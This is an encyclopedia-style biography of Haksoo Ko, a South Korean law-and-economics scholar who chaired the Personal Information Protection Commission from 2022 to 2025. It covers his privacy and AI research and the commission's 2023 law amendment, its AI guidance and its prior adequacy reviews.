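# Haksoo Ko: law professor and chair of South Korea's privacy commission, 2022 to 2025

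## Education, law practice and a chair in law and economics

Haksoo Ko (고학수, born 1967) is a South Korean lawyer and economist who teaches at Seoul National University School of Law. From October 2022 to October 2025 he chaired the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the government agency that enforces South Korea's general privacy law. Before that, he practised law in New York and Seoul, taught at two Korean universities, and presided over the Korean and Asian scholarly associations for law and economics, which studies legal rules by the incentives they create. He returned to his professorship after leaving the commission, and the Future of Privacy Forum's profile *Haksoo Ko* lists him as a senior fellow there. Newspapers spell his name Ko Hak-soo, Ko Hak-su, Goh or Koh. Asia Economy's *Goh Haksoo, Chairperson of the Personal Information Protection Commission*, an interview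 from his last days in office, uses two of these spellings.

### From economics to law practice

Ko took a bachelor's degree in economics at Seoul National University and, according to *고학수 KO, Haksoo*, a profile by the Korean news magazine SisaIN, a master's degree there too. He then earned a JD, the American professional law degree, and a PhD in economics at Columbia University in New York. His published biographies do not give the years of these degrees or the subject of his dissertation. The earliest dated entry in the PIPC's list of his career is from 2000, when he joined the New York firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed as an attorney, so he had presumably finished his law degree by then.

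He stayed in New York until 2004 and then spent about a year at Shin & Kim, a law firm in Seoul. In 2005 he left practice to become an associate professor at Yonsei University's law college. Seoul National University hired him at the same rank in 2007 and made him a full professor in 2010. He kept that post, on leave, while he was in government. He has also taught at Columbia, the National University of Singapore and the University of Hamburg, and held visiting research posts in Brussels, Berkeley and Freiburg.

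Two of his outside appointments were relevant to his later work as chair of the PIPC. From 2010 to 2012 he sat on the board of legal advisers to the Korea Communications Commission, which handled online privacy until the PIPC took over that work in 2020. From 2017 to 2022 he belonged to an advisory committee of the Supreme Court's Sentencing Commission, which deals with how severely to punish crimes.

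### Law and economics

Deciding how heavily to punish is also a standard problem in Ko's field, law and economics. *법경제학 연구* ("Research in Law and Economics"), a 2008 Korean report on legislative evaluation, describes the field's two tasks as predicting how people and firms will respond to a law and evaluating the law.

Suppose a company that stores customer records can buy a security upgrade for 100 million won a year, which would lower the yearly chance of a leak from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The fine for a leak is 3 billion won, but the regulator discovers and punishes only half of all leaks, so a leak costs the company 1.5 billion won in fines on average. The upgrade saves 5 per cent of that, or 75 million won a year, so a company that looks only at the money will not buy it. Either doubling the fine or punishing every leak would raise the saving to 150 million won a year and make the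 upgrade worth buying.

A company that spends *s* on security faces a total cost of *s* + *q*(*s*) × *p* × *F*, where *q*(*s*) is the chance of a leak at that level of spending, *p* is the chance of punishment after a leak, and *F* is the fine. Only the product of *p* and *F* matters to the company. If a leak does harm *H* to the people in the records, the company weighs that harm correctly when *p* × *F* equals *H*, so the fine should be *H*/*p*. If half of all leaks go unpunished, the right fine is twice the harm. The model is crude, since a company close to bankruptcy has little to fear from a fine larger than its assets, and one that would lose customers after a leak has a reason to spend on security even without a regulator.

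Lawyers usually look at the same leak after the harm has happened and ask who was at fault and what that party owes. An economist asks what the rule will lead the next company to do, and the two questions can call for different rules. Lawyers have also complained that the economic method puts a money value on everything, neglects justice and human rights, and relies on assumptions too strict for real disputes.

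Ko taught law and economics, and in 2011 he and Jeonghyun Kim published a paper on how Korean universities were teaching it. *Teaching Law and Economics in Korea* dates the first course to the mid-1980s, at Seoul National University, and describes steadily growing interest since then. Its account of what universities were teaching is based on an informal survey of course offerings. The paper also reports shortages of teachers and researchers who knew both law and economics, of Korean-language textbooks on Korean legal problems, and of Korean court cases and other materials suited to classroom discussion.

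Textbooks were scarce, but Park Se-il had published a Korean book called *Law and Economics* in 1994, and a three-volume Korean collection began to appear in the year of Ko and Kim's article. The shortage of people with Ko's training, a law degree and a doctorate in economics, was harder to fix because that training takes many years.

Ko and Kim expected the largest change to come from South Korea's postgraduate law schools, which had recently changed how the country trained its lawyers. These schools take students who already have a degree, and some of them will have studied economics. Student interest had risen considerably, but the supply of researchers had not kept up. Ko and Kim also thought traditional legal scholars still needed convincing evidence that law and economics was useful for the legal problems Korea faced. Ko had a stake in the subject, so that admission is more telling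 than the report of growing interest.

A later history, *The Evolution of Law and Economics in Korea* by Jeong-Yoo Kim (2025), is more positive. Jeong-Yoo Kim judges that South Korea adopted the field relatively quickly by Asian standards, and credits pioneering scholars and smooth interaction between economics and law, in universities and in practice. This is hard to reconcile with the sceptical law faculties described in 2011, though opinion may have shifted since then, or the two articles may differ in emphasis. Jeong-Yoo Kim still calls for better understanding between the two disciplines and for efforts to attract new scholars, much the same needs that Ko and his co-author had identified.

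Ko directed Seoul National University's Center for Law and Economic Studies from 2014 to 2022. He was also president of the Korean Law and Economics Association from 2015 to 2019 and of the Asian Law and Economics Association from 2019 to 2022. The Korean association was founded in 2002 and the Asian one in 2005.

Ko published an article in 2014 on the procedure for using economic experts in court, and another in 2015 on how to calculate damages when a state expropriates a foreign investor. In *양벌규정에 의한 기업 처벌은 실효적인 기업불법 통제수단인가*, a 2017 master's thesis supervised by Ko, Kwon Bo-won (권보원) used statistics to examine whether punishing companies is an effective way to control corporate wrongdoing. The thesis is about provisions of Korean law that punish a company alongside the employee who broke the rule. By then Ko was also publishing on privacy, the subject that led to his government post.

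### The privacy law and its regulator

The Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), South Korea's general privacy law, dates from March 2011 and applies to public bodies and private organisations. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's text, *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011), includes amendments up to March 2023. It defines personal information as information about a living individual that identifies the person directly, for example by name, resident registration number or picture. The definition also covers information that someone could easily combine with other information to identify the person. Whether this is easy depends on the time, cost and technology it would take.

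Pseudonymised data also count as personal information. These are records with the identifying details removed or replaced, so that identifying the person requires additional information. The law does not cover fully anonymised data.

An organisation that handles personal information must state its purpose, collect the minimum that the purpose requires, and protect the data according to the risk. The data subject, meaning the person whom the information is about, has six listed rights:

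- to receive information about the processing
- to decide whether to consent, and to how much
- to see the data and have them transmitted
- to have the processing stopped and the data corrected or erased
- to obtain redress for damage through a prompt and fair procedure
- to refuse a fully automated decision or ask for an explanation of it

Special rules in other statutes override PIPA, and the largest area they cover is credit data. Under the Credit Information Act, the PIPC supervises ordinary commercial companies, while the Financial Services Commission supervises banks, insurers, credit rating agencies and other financial firms. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.12.2021* (2021), the European Commission accepted that South Korea protects personal data adequately, which allows companies to send data there from Europe without further authorisation. Because of this division,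 the decision leaves out credit information held by organisations under the Financial Services Commission.

The PIPC began in 2011 as a deliberative body that advised the president, and for its first nine years it could do little about violations. The power to investigate and punish them lay mostly with the Ministry of the Interior and Safety and, for online services, with the Korea Communications Commission. On 5 August 2020, amendments to three data statutes, known together as the Data 3 Act, came into force. They made the PIPC a central administrative agency of ministerial rank under the prime minister, with control of its own organisation, staff and budget. According to the PIPC, it took over privacy functions from the ministry and the Korea Communications Commission, as well as the Financial Services Commission's power to investigate and penalise online businesses over personal credit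 information.

The new agency was small, with 154 staff in 14 divisions, according to *Personal Information Protection Commission Officially Launched as Ministerial-Level Agency on the 5th*, Kim Heung-soon's Asia Economy report from the eve of the launch. One bureau made policy, including policy on artificial intelligence and pseudonymised data. Another investigated violations, handled administrative fines (which an agency imposes without a criminal court) and supported the mediation of disputes. The reform's stated aim was to harmonise the protection of personal information with its use, and the agency promised to support companies that regulate themselves. Ko later spoke in similar terms as chair, but the aim was already official policy two years before he arrived.

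The 2020 reform and the European Union's adequacy decision both came under Ko's predecessor, Yoon Jong-in. Kim reports that an independent, unified regulator was one of the main conditions in the adequacy talks, and EU Monitor describes the reform, with its stronger powers of investigation and enforcement, as a major step in them. Yoon was a career civil servant. Ryu and Son record in *President Moon Appoints Kim Dae-ji, Deputy Commissioner of the National Tax Service* that he had been vice minister of the interior and a standing commissioner of the old PIPC.

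The PIPC has nine members, and only the chair and vice chair are full-time. The president appoints both on the prime minister's proposal. The chair proposes two of the other seven members, the president's party recommends two, and the other parties in the National Assembly recommend three. The president then appoints them. Members may not belong to a political party and must have a qualifying background, such as ten years as a judge, prosecutor or lawyer, or five years as an associate professor or above with expertise in the field. Ko's career list shows about five years in legal practice, so he qualified through his university career.

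These rules limit how much of the agency's record can be attributed to any one chair. The chair represents the PIPC, runs its meetings and oversees its work, but fines, corrective orders and the agency's own rules all go to a vote. A majority of members must attend, and a majority of those present decides, so the chair has one vote in nine at a full meeting. Ko also did not choose the colleagues he started with. Kim's *Gaebowi Appoints 7 Non-Standing Members... Completes Committee Formation* reported the appointment of part-time members whose terms ran until August 2023, ten months after Ko took office. On legislation, the chair can speak at cabinet meetings and recommend that the prime minister submit a bill.

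PIPC members have some protection from the government that appoints them. The prime minister's general power to direct government agencies does not cover the PIPC's investigations, penalties, or handling of complaints and disputes. The president can dismiss a member only for long-term incapacity, disqualification, or a breach of duty.

The commission's chair needs no confirmation hearing, Lee Ki-min noted in *President Yoon Appoints Seoul National University Professor Ko Hak-su*. Members serve three-year terms and may serve a second. Yoon Jong-in resigned in September 2022 with about a year of his term left, but a replacement starts a new term, so Ko received a full three years.

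## Research on privacy and AI before public office

In *Law and Technology of Data Privacy*, Ko (2012) applied the economics of incentives to privacy regulators. Data routinely cross borders, so one country's privacy rules affect people and companies elsewhere. An authority that answers to its own country has little reason to consider those effects.

A rule might bring a country's residents benefits worth 10 billion won a year while costing its own companies 6 billion and foreign companies 8 billion. The national authority would adopt the rule because the country gains 4 billion, although the world as a whole loses 4 billion. The same incentive can also make rules too weak, since a country that hosts many data companies may regulate them lightly if most of the people whose data they hold live abroad.

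Several governments were preparing privacy reforms at the time, and Ko warned that separate national and regional rules could fragment enforcement worldwide and leave everyone worse off. He argued for international coordination and harmonisation, and discussed possible ways to arrange it. The economic argument leaves open how far harmonisation should go, because a common rule removes the spillovers but also overrides differences in how much privacy people in different countries want.

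### The critique of South Korea's privacy law

In *Structure and Enforcement of Data Privacy Law in South Korea*, Ko, Leitner and colleagues (2016) called the country's privacy regime arguably one of the strictest in the world but doubted that the strictness was protecting people. Their four main criticisms concerned consent, divided enforcement, weak remedies and unclear rules. The paper came out as a working draft in October 2016, and the journal *International Data Privacy Law* published the finished version in April 2017.

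Under PIPA as it stood then, a company had to tell people what it would collect and get their agreement first. It needed separate consent for sensitive data such as health records, for official identity numbers, and for transfers abroad. The law listed exceptions, including one for a company's legitimate interests, but companies seem to have rarely used that one. It was unclear what counted as a legitimate interest or who had the authority to decide. The emphasis on consent had a constitutional basis. In a 2005 case about the fingerprinting of nearly all adult citizens, the Constitutional Court had recognised a right to control one's own personal information.

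Ko and colleagues objected that consent was hard to obtain, but that once a company had it, the company could pass the data on, send them abroad or collect sensitive details with virtually no further restriction. Regulators had little room to intervene. In the European Union, by contrast, regulators decide whether a foreign country protects data well enough to receive them.

One of the paper's examples is a prize draw in which the retail chain Home Plus collected entrants' personal details to sell to insurance companies. The entrants had consented, but on a form with print so small that challengers called it practically illegible. The draw led the competition regulator to fine the company, prosecutors to charge it and customers to sue it. When the working paper appeared, a district court had cleared Home Plus of the criminal charges and an appeal was pending.

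No single agency could have handled the whole affair, because the PIPC did not yet have its enforcement powers and other agencies each enforced different statutes. In practice, police and prosecutors had come to investigate privacy violations, and prosecutors tended to move faster than the agencies. Ko, Leitner and colleagues put the complaint more bluntly in the journal version (2017) than in the draft, writing that governance and enforcement were "too fragmented to achieve consistent policy outcomes". The 2020 reform of the PIPC addressed much of this complaint.

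Victims of leaks also recovered little. Hackers took the records of more than 10 million users from the shopping site Auction in 2008, and about 146,600 of those users sued. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that Auction had taken reasonable precautions and owed them nothing. In an earlier case, an employee of a subsidiary of the oil company GS Caltex had copied a customer database to sell. The court denied damages because the data had not reached outsiders. Lower courts compensated some victims, but the awards the paper lists ranged from 100,000 to 300,000 won each, or about 80 to 250 US dollars.

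The Auction figures show how weak an incentive such lawsuits create. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of the affected users sued. If Auction had lost and paid each plaintiff 300,000 won, it would have paid about 44 billion won, compared with at least 3 trillion won to compensate everyone. The National Assembly had since raised the maximum administrative fine under several statutes to 3 per cent of the relevant sales. It had also allowed damages of up to 3 million won without proof of actual harm, and up to triple damages in serious cases. Ko and colleagues saw no sign yet that these changes were working, but they thought the threat of criminal punishment deterred some violations.

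### When a device number counts as personal information

The complaint about unclear rules rests largely on a case about a smartphone app for instant share prices, which the Seoul Central District Court decided in February 2011. On installation, the app collected the phone's IMEI, which identifies the handset, and a second number that identifies the SIM card. The developer could use these numbers to recognise a returning phone and tailor its service to earlier searches.

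Neither number reveals a name. Mobile carriers, however, keep records that link both numbers to a subscriber's name, date of birth and address. Whether the numbers were personal information depended on how easily someone could link them to a person, so the case raised two questions:

- Could the developer obtain the carriers' records?
- If it had them, could it easily match them to the numbers it had collected?

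Ko and colleagues thought the answer to the first question was almost certainly no, because they could hardly imagine a lawful way for the developer to get the records. The court held that this did not matter and considered only the second question. It answered yes and ruled that the device numbers were personal information, so the developer needed consent to collect them.

In 2013 a court in Daejeon similarly interpreted personal information broadly enough to include the last four digits of a mobile phone number. Someone who already has the number in a contact list can identify its owner from those digits, but a stranger is left with about 10,000 possible numbers. Neither case reached an appeal court. The paper argues that if other judges followed the same reasoning, virtually any information related to individuals would count as personal.

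The Seoul court's caution is defensible. A leak in early 2014 exposed credit card data on most of the country's adults, and a similar leak of a carrier's records would link an anonymous device number to its owner. A company can also build a detailed profile around a device number without learning a name. But if the test ignores access, companies have little reason to keep their data hard to link to individuals, since doing so doesn't loosen the consent rules for them. The app's developer would have a stronger argument under PIPA's present definition, which takes into account how hard identification would be.

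Ko and his colleagues concluded that the law might be holding back data businesses without giving people better protection. Their best evidence is that South Korea had almost no data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) and that leaks continued despite the strict rules. Neither fact shows what would have happened under a different law, and they conceded that useful data on how privacy law works in practice are rarely available. They recommended clearer guidance on what makes consent valid and closer cooperation between enforcers.

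Ko acknowledged in the paper that he had received money from Google's research awards programme. The Future of Privacy Forum also lists a Google Faculty Research Award among his honours. Google collects personal data on a large scale and stood to gain from looser consent rules, but the paper's criticism of low fines and small damages hardly served the interests of large data companies.

### Prediction and the law

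Ko's next major subject was machine learning, in which a computer program learns patterns from data. His co-author Sangchul Park had practised technology law at the Seoul firm Kim & Chang and joined Seoul National University's law school in 2020. In *Machine Learning and Law and Economics*, Park and Ko (2020) argue that legal economists had mostly used statistics to explain the past, although lawmakers and courts often need to predict the future.

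An economist might ask how strongly a company's debt affected its chance of surviving bankruptcy, holding other factors fixed. A court might only want to know whether the next company will survive. A model that answers the first question well can do badly on the second. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is error that no model can remove. Bias is error from a model too simple or too rigid to capture the real pattern, and variance measures how much a model's predictions would change if it were trained on a different sample. Traditional methods concentrate on reducing bias, but reducing it too far can raise variance because the model starts to fit chance patterns in the data.

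Park and Ko illustrate this with an invented bankruptcy court that has records of 40 company reorganisations, including two unusual ones from the 1997 Asian financial crisis. The model predicts whether each company will survive or go into liquidation from its debt-to-equity ratio and profit margin. Park and Ko fit it to 28 randomly chosen cases and test it on the other 12. A conventional model gets seven right. They then add a penalty on large coefficients to limit the influence of a few unusual cases. With a penalty equal to the sum of the squared coefficients multiplied by a constant, the model gets ten right. This improvement on invented data does not prove that the method is better, and Park and Ko acknowledge that such penalties do not always help.

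The legal difficulties start when a prediction affects someone's liberty. Some American courts consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Park and Ko cite an experiment by Dressel and Farid (2018) in which COMPAS, using 137 pieces of information about each person, predicted no better than untrained people or a simple formula using only two. Critics also suspected it of overstating the risk posed by Black defendants. But Park and Ko also cite Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who estimated that an algorithm making New York City's bail decisions could cut the jail population by 42 per cent without increasing crime. South Korea had its own risk scales for sex offenders and other offenders. Park and Ko favoured treating such a model like an expert witness, whose evidence a judge can weigh and reject.

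They also report a mathematical result about fairness. Suppose that half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend, and that a program can only give each person their group's average risk. The scores of 50 and 20 per cent are accurate for each group. But people in group A who will never reoffend get a score of 50 per cent, while such people in group B get 20. Giving everyone a score of 35 per cent would remove that gap, but the scores would be wrong for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017) proved that, outside special cases, no scoring method can satisfy all such conditions at once, so someone has to choose between them.

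Openness also has a drawback. If a lender publishes its full scoring formula, applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, which makes the scores less useful. Park and Ko wanted economists to look for the point at which the benefit of a working model balances human autonomy and other values. When an automated system causes harm, they would hold liable whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, whether developer, manufacturer, seller or user.

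Near the end of the paper, Park and Ko returned to consent, describing consent-based data protection laws as one of the biggest hurdles to AI development in Asia. They saw pseudonymised data as a promising compromise. South Korea had just begun to allow its use without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving. They criticised earlier approaches to privacy for aiming at zero risk, and called for an economic analysis that weighed protection against use.

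### Contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic, which reached South Korea in January 2020, was a real case of that trade-off. Ko co-wrote papers about it for the medical journal JAMA in 2020, the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy in 2021 and a Cambridge handbook in 2022.

South Korea avoided a full lockdown and relied heavily on tracing the contacts of infected people. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, the National Assembly had allowed health authorities to collect phone location data, card payments, public transport records, CCTV footage, and medical and immigration records without the usual consent during an epidemic. A system launched in March 2020 gave investigators location and card data almost in real time. The location data showed which phones had been near a given mast, and masts in central Seoul are only 50 to 100 metres apart.

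In May 2020 investigators tried to trace 4,961 people after an outbreak at a nightclub in Itaewon, a district of Seoul, but could reach only 2,032 by telephone. Many visitors had written false details in the club's paper register, fearing that the authorities would expose their sexual orientation. The government then introduced electronic check-in with QR codes. The companies that issued the codes held visitors' identities, while a public agency held the place and time of each visit. Officials combined the two only when a visitor tested positive, and the system deleted the records after four weeks.

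Local governments also published the movements of infected people. Early notices left out full names but often gave a person's sex, age and occupation or area of residence, along with a detailed itinerary. Readers identified some patients and ridiculed them, and shops and restaurants on the published routes lost customers. In *Information Technology–Based Tracing Strategy in Response to COVID-19 in South Korea*, Park, Choi and Ko (2020) proposed using aggregated data instead of individual data, which they thought would protect privacy without making the response less effective. Government guidelines had moved in the same direction by the end of June 2020, calling for lists of places visited with no individual timelines.

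In their handbook chapter, Ko, Park and Lim defend the collection of personal data but criticise the detailed disclosures. Many other countries used phone apps that recorded nearby phones by Bluetooth and kept less information in government hands. Ko, Park and Lim note that such apps need wide use, by some estimates 60 to 75 per cent of the population, and depend on infected people to report themselves. They conclude that publishing aggregated routes had been enough for public health. Naming a shop served no purpose when investigators could already identify everyone who had visited it.

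Kyungsin Park (2024), a law professor at Korea University and director of the advocacy group Open Net Korea, argues that the debate focused on disclosure, although collection mattered more both to controlling the disease and to the invasion of privacy. He calls the system "the world's only non-consensual, non-judicial location tracking among democracies", though Ko, Park and Lim name Israel as another country with a centralised approach. Activists also challenged the collection of phone-mast data before the Constitutional Court, which in 2018 had ruled against prosecutors who used similar data in a criminal investigation.

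The chapter argues that the government was unlikely to keep using the system for surveillance after the pandemic, because a single health agency controlled the data and any other use would need a new legal basis. The legal requirement is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the National Assembly had passed the 2015 disclosure rule within about a month of receiving the bill, with little time for debate about privacy. The extensive tracking of patients stopped in April 2022, according to *Differential impacts of health systems and sociocultural environment on vulnerable populations*, a comparison of four Asia-Pacific countries.

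### Research groups and advisory posts

Yong Lim, a co-author of the handbook chapter, also worked with Ko at the SNU AI Policy Initiative (SAPI). Seoul National University places SAPI within its Center for Law and Economics and lists Lim as director since 2017. Ko's biographies list him as co-director. SAPI brings together academics and practitioners from South Korea and abroad to discuss AI policy, according to the Center for Trustworthy AI's *Seoul AI Policy Conference 2025* (2025). By 2021 Ko was also associate director of the SNU AI Institute, according to SisaIN.

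From 2020 to 2022, Ko was president of the Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law. A later president, Kyoungjin Choi, chaired the committee that drafted the 2023 amendment to PIPA, according to the OECD's *Kyoungjin Choi*.

Ko also advised the government on access to data. According to the PIPC's summary of his career, he sat on the health ministry's advisory board on medical data policy from 2018 to 2022. In 2021 and 2022 he chaired the legal task force of the data committee under the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. He became the first principal investigator of the university's Center for Trustworthy AI, which started work in 2022. In *Initial Principal Investigator’s Message*, Ko recalls that he gave up that research soon after it began, when he became chair of the PIPC.

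## New rules and AI guidance as commission chair

President Yoon Suk-yeol named Ko chair of the PIPC on 6 October 2022, and Ko took office the next day. Lee Ki-min reported that the presidential office called him a top expert on personal information and expected him to advance both the protection and safe use of personal data. Jenny Lee (2022) reported in *South Korea's new privacy chief pledges rigorous enforcement against privacy violations* that he promised tough action against leaks from both companies and public bodies. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after Ko took office.

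Ko had a small agency to respond with. In November 2023 it employed 172 people in four departments, making it one of the smallest agencies of ministerial rank, according to Jenny Lee's *South Korea's privacy chief reflects on a year of transformation* (2023). When reporters asked about his regrets that December, he named the shortage of staff and money, according to Asia Economy's *Big Tech Cannot Ignore Korea*. His vice chair, Choi Jang-hyuk, was a former secretary general whom Yoon had appointed nine days before Ko.

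### The 2023 amendment

The main change to PIPA in Ko's term was an amendment that the government had drafted under his predecessor. Kim Yeon-jin (2023) traces its history in *개정 개인정보 보호법에 관한 시론적 고찰*. The government settled its draft on 23 December 2020, took comments in early 2021 and sent the bill to the National Assembly that September, a year before Ko's appointment. A subcommittee discussed it in November 2021 and again in November 2022, a few weeks after Ko arrived. The Assembly combined it with 20 bills from its own members and passed the result on 27 February 2023. Most of the amendment took effect on 15 September 2023.

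The bill the cabinet approved in 2021 already contained the right to transfer data, rights over automated decisions and new rules on sending data abroad, Koo reported at the time in *Please Send My Personal Information to Other Companies*. Ko led the agency through the last months of debate and then as it put the law into practice.

The amendment made it easier for companies to collect data without consent. They could already do so when a contract made it unavoidable, as when a home shopping company needs an address for a delivery. The amendment deleted the word "unavoidably", so a company now has to show only that it needs the data for the contract. This reduced the dependence on consent that Ko had criticised as a scholar.

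PIPA had exempted data processed temporarily for urgent public health needs, such as epidemics, from most of its provisions. The amendment also ended that exemption and made such needs one of the grounds for collecting data without consent, so the law's other duties now apply to those data.

For transfers abroad, PIPA had generally required the data subject's consent. The amendment allows a transfer on any one of five grounds:

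- the data subject gives separate consent
- a law or treaty provides for the transfer
- a contract with the data subject requires processing or storage abroad, and the company discloses this
- the recipient holds a privacy certificate that the PIPC accepts and takes the required safeguards
- the PIPC finds that the destination protects data at substantially the same level as South Korea

The PIPC can also order a company to stop sending data abroad if the transfer breaks these rules or puts people at clear risk of harm. The company then has seven days to object.

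The rights over automated decisions took effect on 15 March 2024. For example, a job applicant rejected by a company's software with no human involvement can refuse the decision if it seriously affects their rights or duties. Under draft standards summarised by the law firm Hwawoo (2024), the company must then suspend the decision, or have a person reconsider the case and report the result. The applicant can also ask for a concise explanation, or for a review that corrects mistaken data and runs the process again. A company may decline any of these requests for a good reason, after weighing the applicant's interests against its own and those of others.

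The right to refuse has a large exception. If a company gave clear advance notice of the automated decision in a consent form or contract, it owes only an explanation or a review, according to a March 2024 note by Shin & Kim, the Seoul firm where Ko once worked. An employer could therefore remove the right by adding a clear notice to its application form. The right still depends on notice and consent, which the amendment was meant to make less important.

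Many government decisions also fall outside these rights. In February 2023 the Assembly's judiciary committee excluded automated decisions that agencies make under the general law on public administration, after a member, Park Ju-min, said the two laws conflicted. Asia Economy's *3% Fine on Sales for Personal Data Breach* reported that the PIPC's announcement the following month still gave the selection of welfare recipients as an example of a decision that people could refuse or question. Kim Yeon-jin, a PIPC researcher writing in a personal capacity, wanted the law to ban, in principle, automated decisions based on sensitive data.

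### MyData

MyData puts the right to transfer data into practice. For example, a customer of an online shop can tell the shop to send their purchase history to a new service that makes recommendations from it, or can ask for a copy. The shop must provide the data in a form that computers can process, as far as time, cost and technology reasonably allow.

The right mainly covers electronic data that the shop processes with the customer's consent or under a contract. It does not cover anything the shop has worked out by analysing them, so the shop would have to send the list of purchases but could keep its prediction of what the customer will buy next. A company that receives the data must be a specialised data manager under PIPA or meet set security and technical standards.

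South Korea had created a similar right for credit data in 2020, and the amendment provided a legal basis for extending it to every sector. Ko told Jenny Lee that MyData would challenge large companies' hold over data and help new businesses start. Companies have more reason to treat customers well when they know those customers can take their records to a rival, but this works only if people use the right and rivals can interpret the records.

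At the end of 2023, the PIPC planned to publish the detailed rules by June 2024 and start the wider scheme in March 2025. In its biography of Lee Jeongryeol, the secretary general for most of Ko's term, the PIPC credits him with declaring the "world's first full implementation of the MyData system". However, the amendment binds only organisations that meet thresholds set by decree, which take account of sales, the amount of data held and the ability to process it.

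### Principles instead of fixed rules

Ko had more influence over the agency's AI policy, which the PIPC developed during his first year and published on 3 August 2023. Sales in the South Korean AI industry had roughly doubled in two years, to about 4 trillion won in 2022, and companies complained that they could not tell how PIPA applied to their work. The PIPC chose to regulate by principles instead of detailed rules.

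A fixed rule might require a company to blur every face in the videos it uses to train a program, whereas a principle would require it to keep the risk to the people in the videos low, by whatever method it chooses. Principles cope better with new technology, but they leave a company less sure that the regulator will accept its choice. Ko thought there was no alternative to principles. In July 2024 he told the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea that PIPA dated from the "analog era" and that technology was changing too fast for rules to keep up, according to Cho's *Amcham hosts discussion on privacy policies in AI era*.

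The PIPC's 2023 announcement covered each stage of AI development. Developers should plan for privacy from the start, with engineers and privacy staff working together. The considerations for collecting data differ for ordinary personal data, public data, video, and biometric data such as face scans. Developers may train a model on pseudonymised data without consent, but must guard against someone combining the data with other records to identify people. Once the service is running, they must be open about how it uses data and let people exercise their rights. The PIPC left the details of this last stage for later guidance.

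The agency also said it would judge a company's precautions by how hard it had tried to reduce the risks, because nobody could remove all of them in advance. Ko said practical efforts to limit harm mattered more than an unconditional pursuit of "zero risk". He and Sangchul Park had criticised the same pursuit in their 2020 paper, so this idea from his scholarship seems to have reached the agency's policy.

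The PIPC opened an AI Privacy Team in October 2023 to deal with the uncertainty. The team could tell a company how the law applied to its project. If the law prohibited the project, the team could point the company to the regulatory sandbox, which suspends a rule for a limited trial. If the company could comply by adding safeguards, it could apply for a prior adequacy review.

The PIPC then issued more specific guidance, some of it late. It published its guidance on public data on 17 July 2024, although it had planned to do so in March. Developers of large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, train them partly on text from public web pages, and they cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned there for consent. In the 2023 plan, the PIPC therefore promised criteria for relying on a company's legitimate interests, an exception that companies had rarely used when Ko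 studied it in 2016. RegTech Analyst's *South Korea issues AI privacy guidelines* also describes legitimate interests as the basis of the agency's approach to public data. Developers can use this exception to process data lawfully without consent, but they have to justify each use.

On 6 August 2025 the PIPC published guidelines for companies that build on commercial language models or adapt open ones. Asia Economy's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development* summarises them. A company must first set a specific and lawful purpose, and should not assume that it may freely copy public personal data. Before training, it should delete or disguise resident registration numbers, bank account numbers and credit card numbers. It should also prepare for attacks that extract personal data from a finished model, and report serious weaknesses to its board or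 an equivalent body. To improve its AI services, it may use data that it collected with consent, under a contract or for its legitimate interests.

Ko presented this approach as a South Korean alternative to European and American policy. South Korea has its own large technology companies, such as Naver and Kakao, and Ko said the PIPC was willing to "reflect industry-wide voices more than the EU" (Jie, 2023, *South Korea strives to set global standards for data protection*).

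### The prior adequacy review

Principles are of most use to a company that can find out in advance how the regulator will apply them. The prior adequacy review provides this for companies planning AI services or other new technology whose position under PIPA is unclear. It works in four steps:

1. The company applies with a plan that sets out the data it will collect, how it will process them, the risks it expects and the safeguards it proposes.
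2. The PIPC and the company work out how the service can comply with PIPA. The agency aims to report the result within 60 days of the application.
3. The company puts the agreed safeguards in place, and the PIPC checks them.
4. If the PIPC is satisfied, it imposes no administrative sanctions over the matters it has reviewed.

The protection lapses if the circumstances change, and it covers only the agency's own sanctions, so customers can still sue. The pilot began on 13 October 2023, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC to commence AI oversight* (2023), and the PIPC adopted permanent operating rules on 27 March 2024.

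On the same day, the PIPC cleared a face payment service from the finance app Toss. Customers first prove their identity with an official document, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted preliminary adequacy decision on face payment service*. At the till, the system recognises the customer's face and authorises the payment. By September 2025, Toss had introduced the service at 200,000 shops.

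A stolen face scan is more serious than a stolen password because its owner cannot change their face. In Asia Economy's *A 'Prevention Bureau' Is Needed to Reduce New Technology Risks* (2025), Ko said that companies using facial recognition had addressed privacy concerns by processing faces in real time without storing the images in a database. This reduces the damage a leak could do but may not remove the danger, because a system has to compare a face with an earlier record, and facial measurements can also identify a person.

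Toss later offered a service called Face Pass, which checks identities at event venues to stop ticket touts. In January 2025 the PIPC clarified that its earlier approval did not cover Face Pass, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission clarified that Toss's "Face Pass" service has not undergone review*. Although Face Pass used the same kind of technology, Toss could not rely on that approval because the purpose and setting were different.

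The PIPC also cleared a tool from Meta, the owner of Facebook, that looks for fake celebrity advertisements. With a celebrity's consent, Meta stores a record of their facial features and compares it with the faces in suspicious advertisements. Meta removes an advertisement if the faces match, and deletes the record if the celebrity withdraws consent. People can object to a removal, and staff review cases.

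By the end of September 2025, the PIPC had worked out compliance plans for 15 services. Asia Economy counted seven as launched or in testing, while MLex's *South Korea's PIPC says companies credit pre-launch reviews with cutting legal uncertainty* (2025) describes all seven as launched and past their follow-up checks. Fifteen plans in two years is a small number for a growing industry, so the scheme's wider value depends on what other companies can learn from the results. Participants asked the PIPC to publish more anonymised decisions. The agency promised summaries later that year and said it would seek a firmer legal basis for the scheme.

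### Trust and the wider use of data

People had often asked Ko whether he favoured protecting data or using it. He told Jenny Lee in 2023 that this was "not a matter of choice between the two" and that the real issue was trust. He argued that people who control their data and see companies handle it safely will be willing to let companies use it. Companies can then build better services, which gives people more reason to take part. In March 2023 he called this a virtuous cycle.

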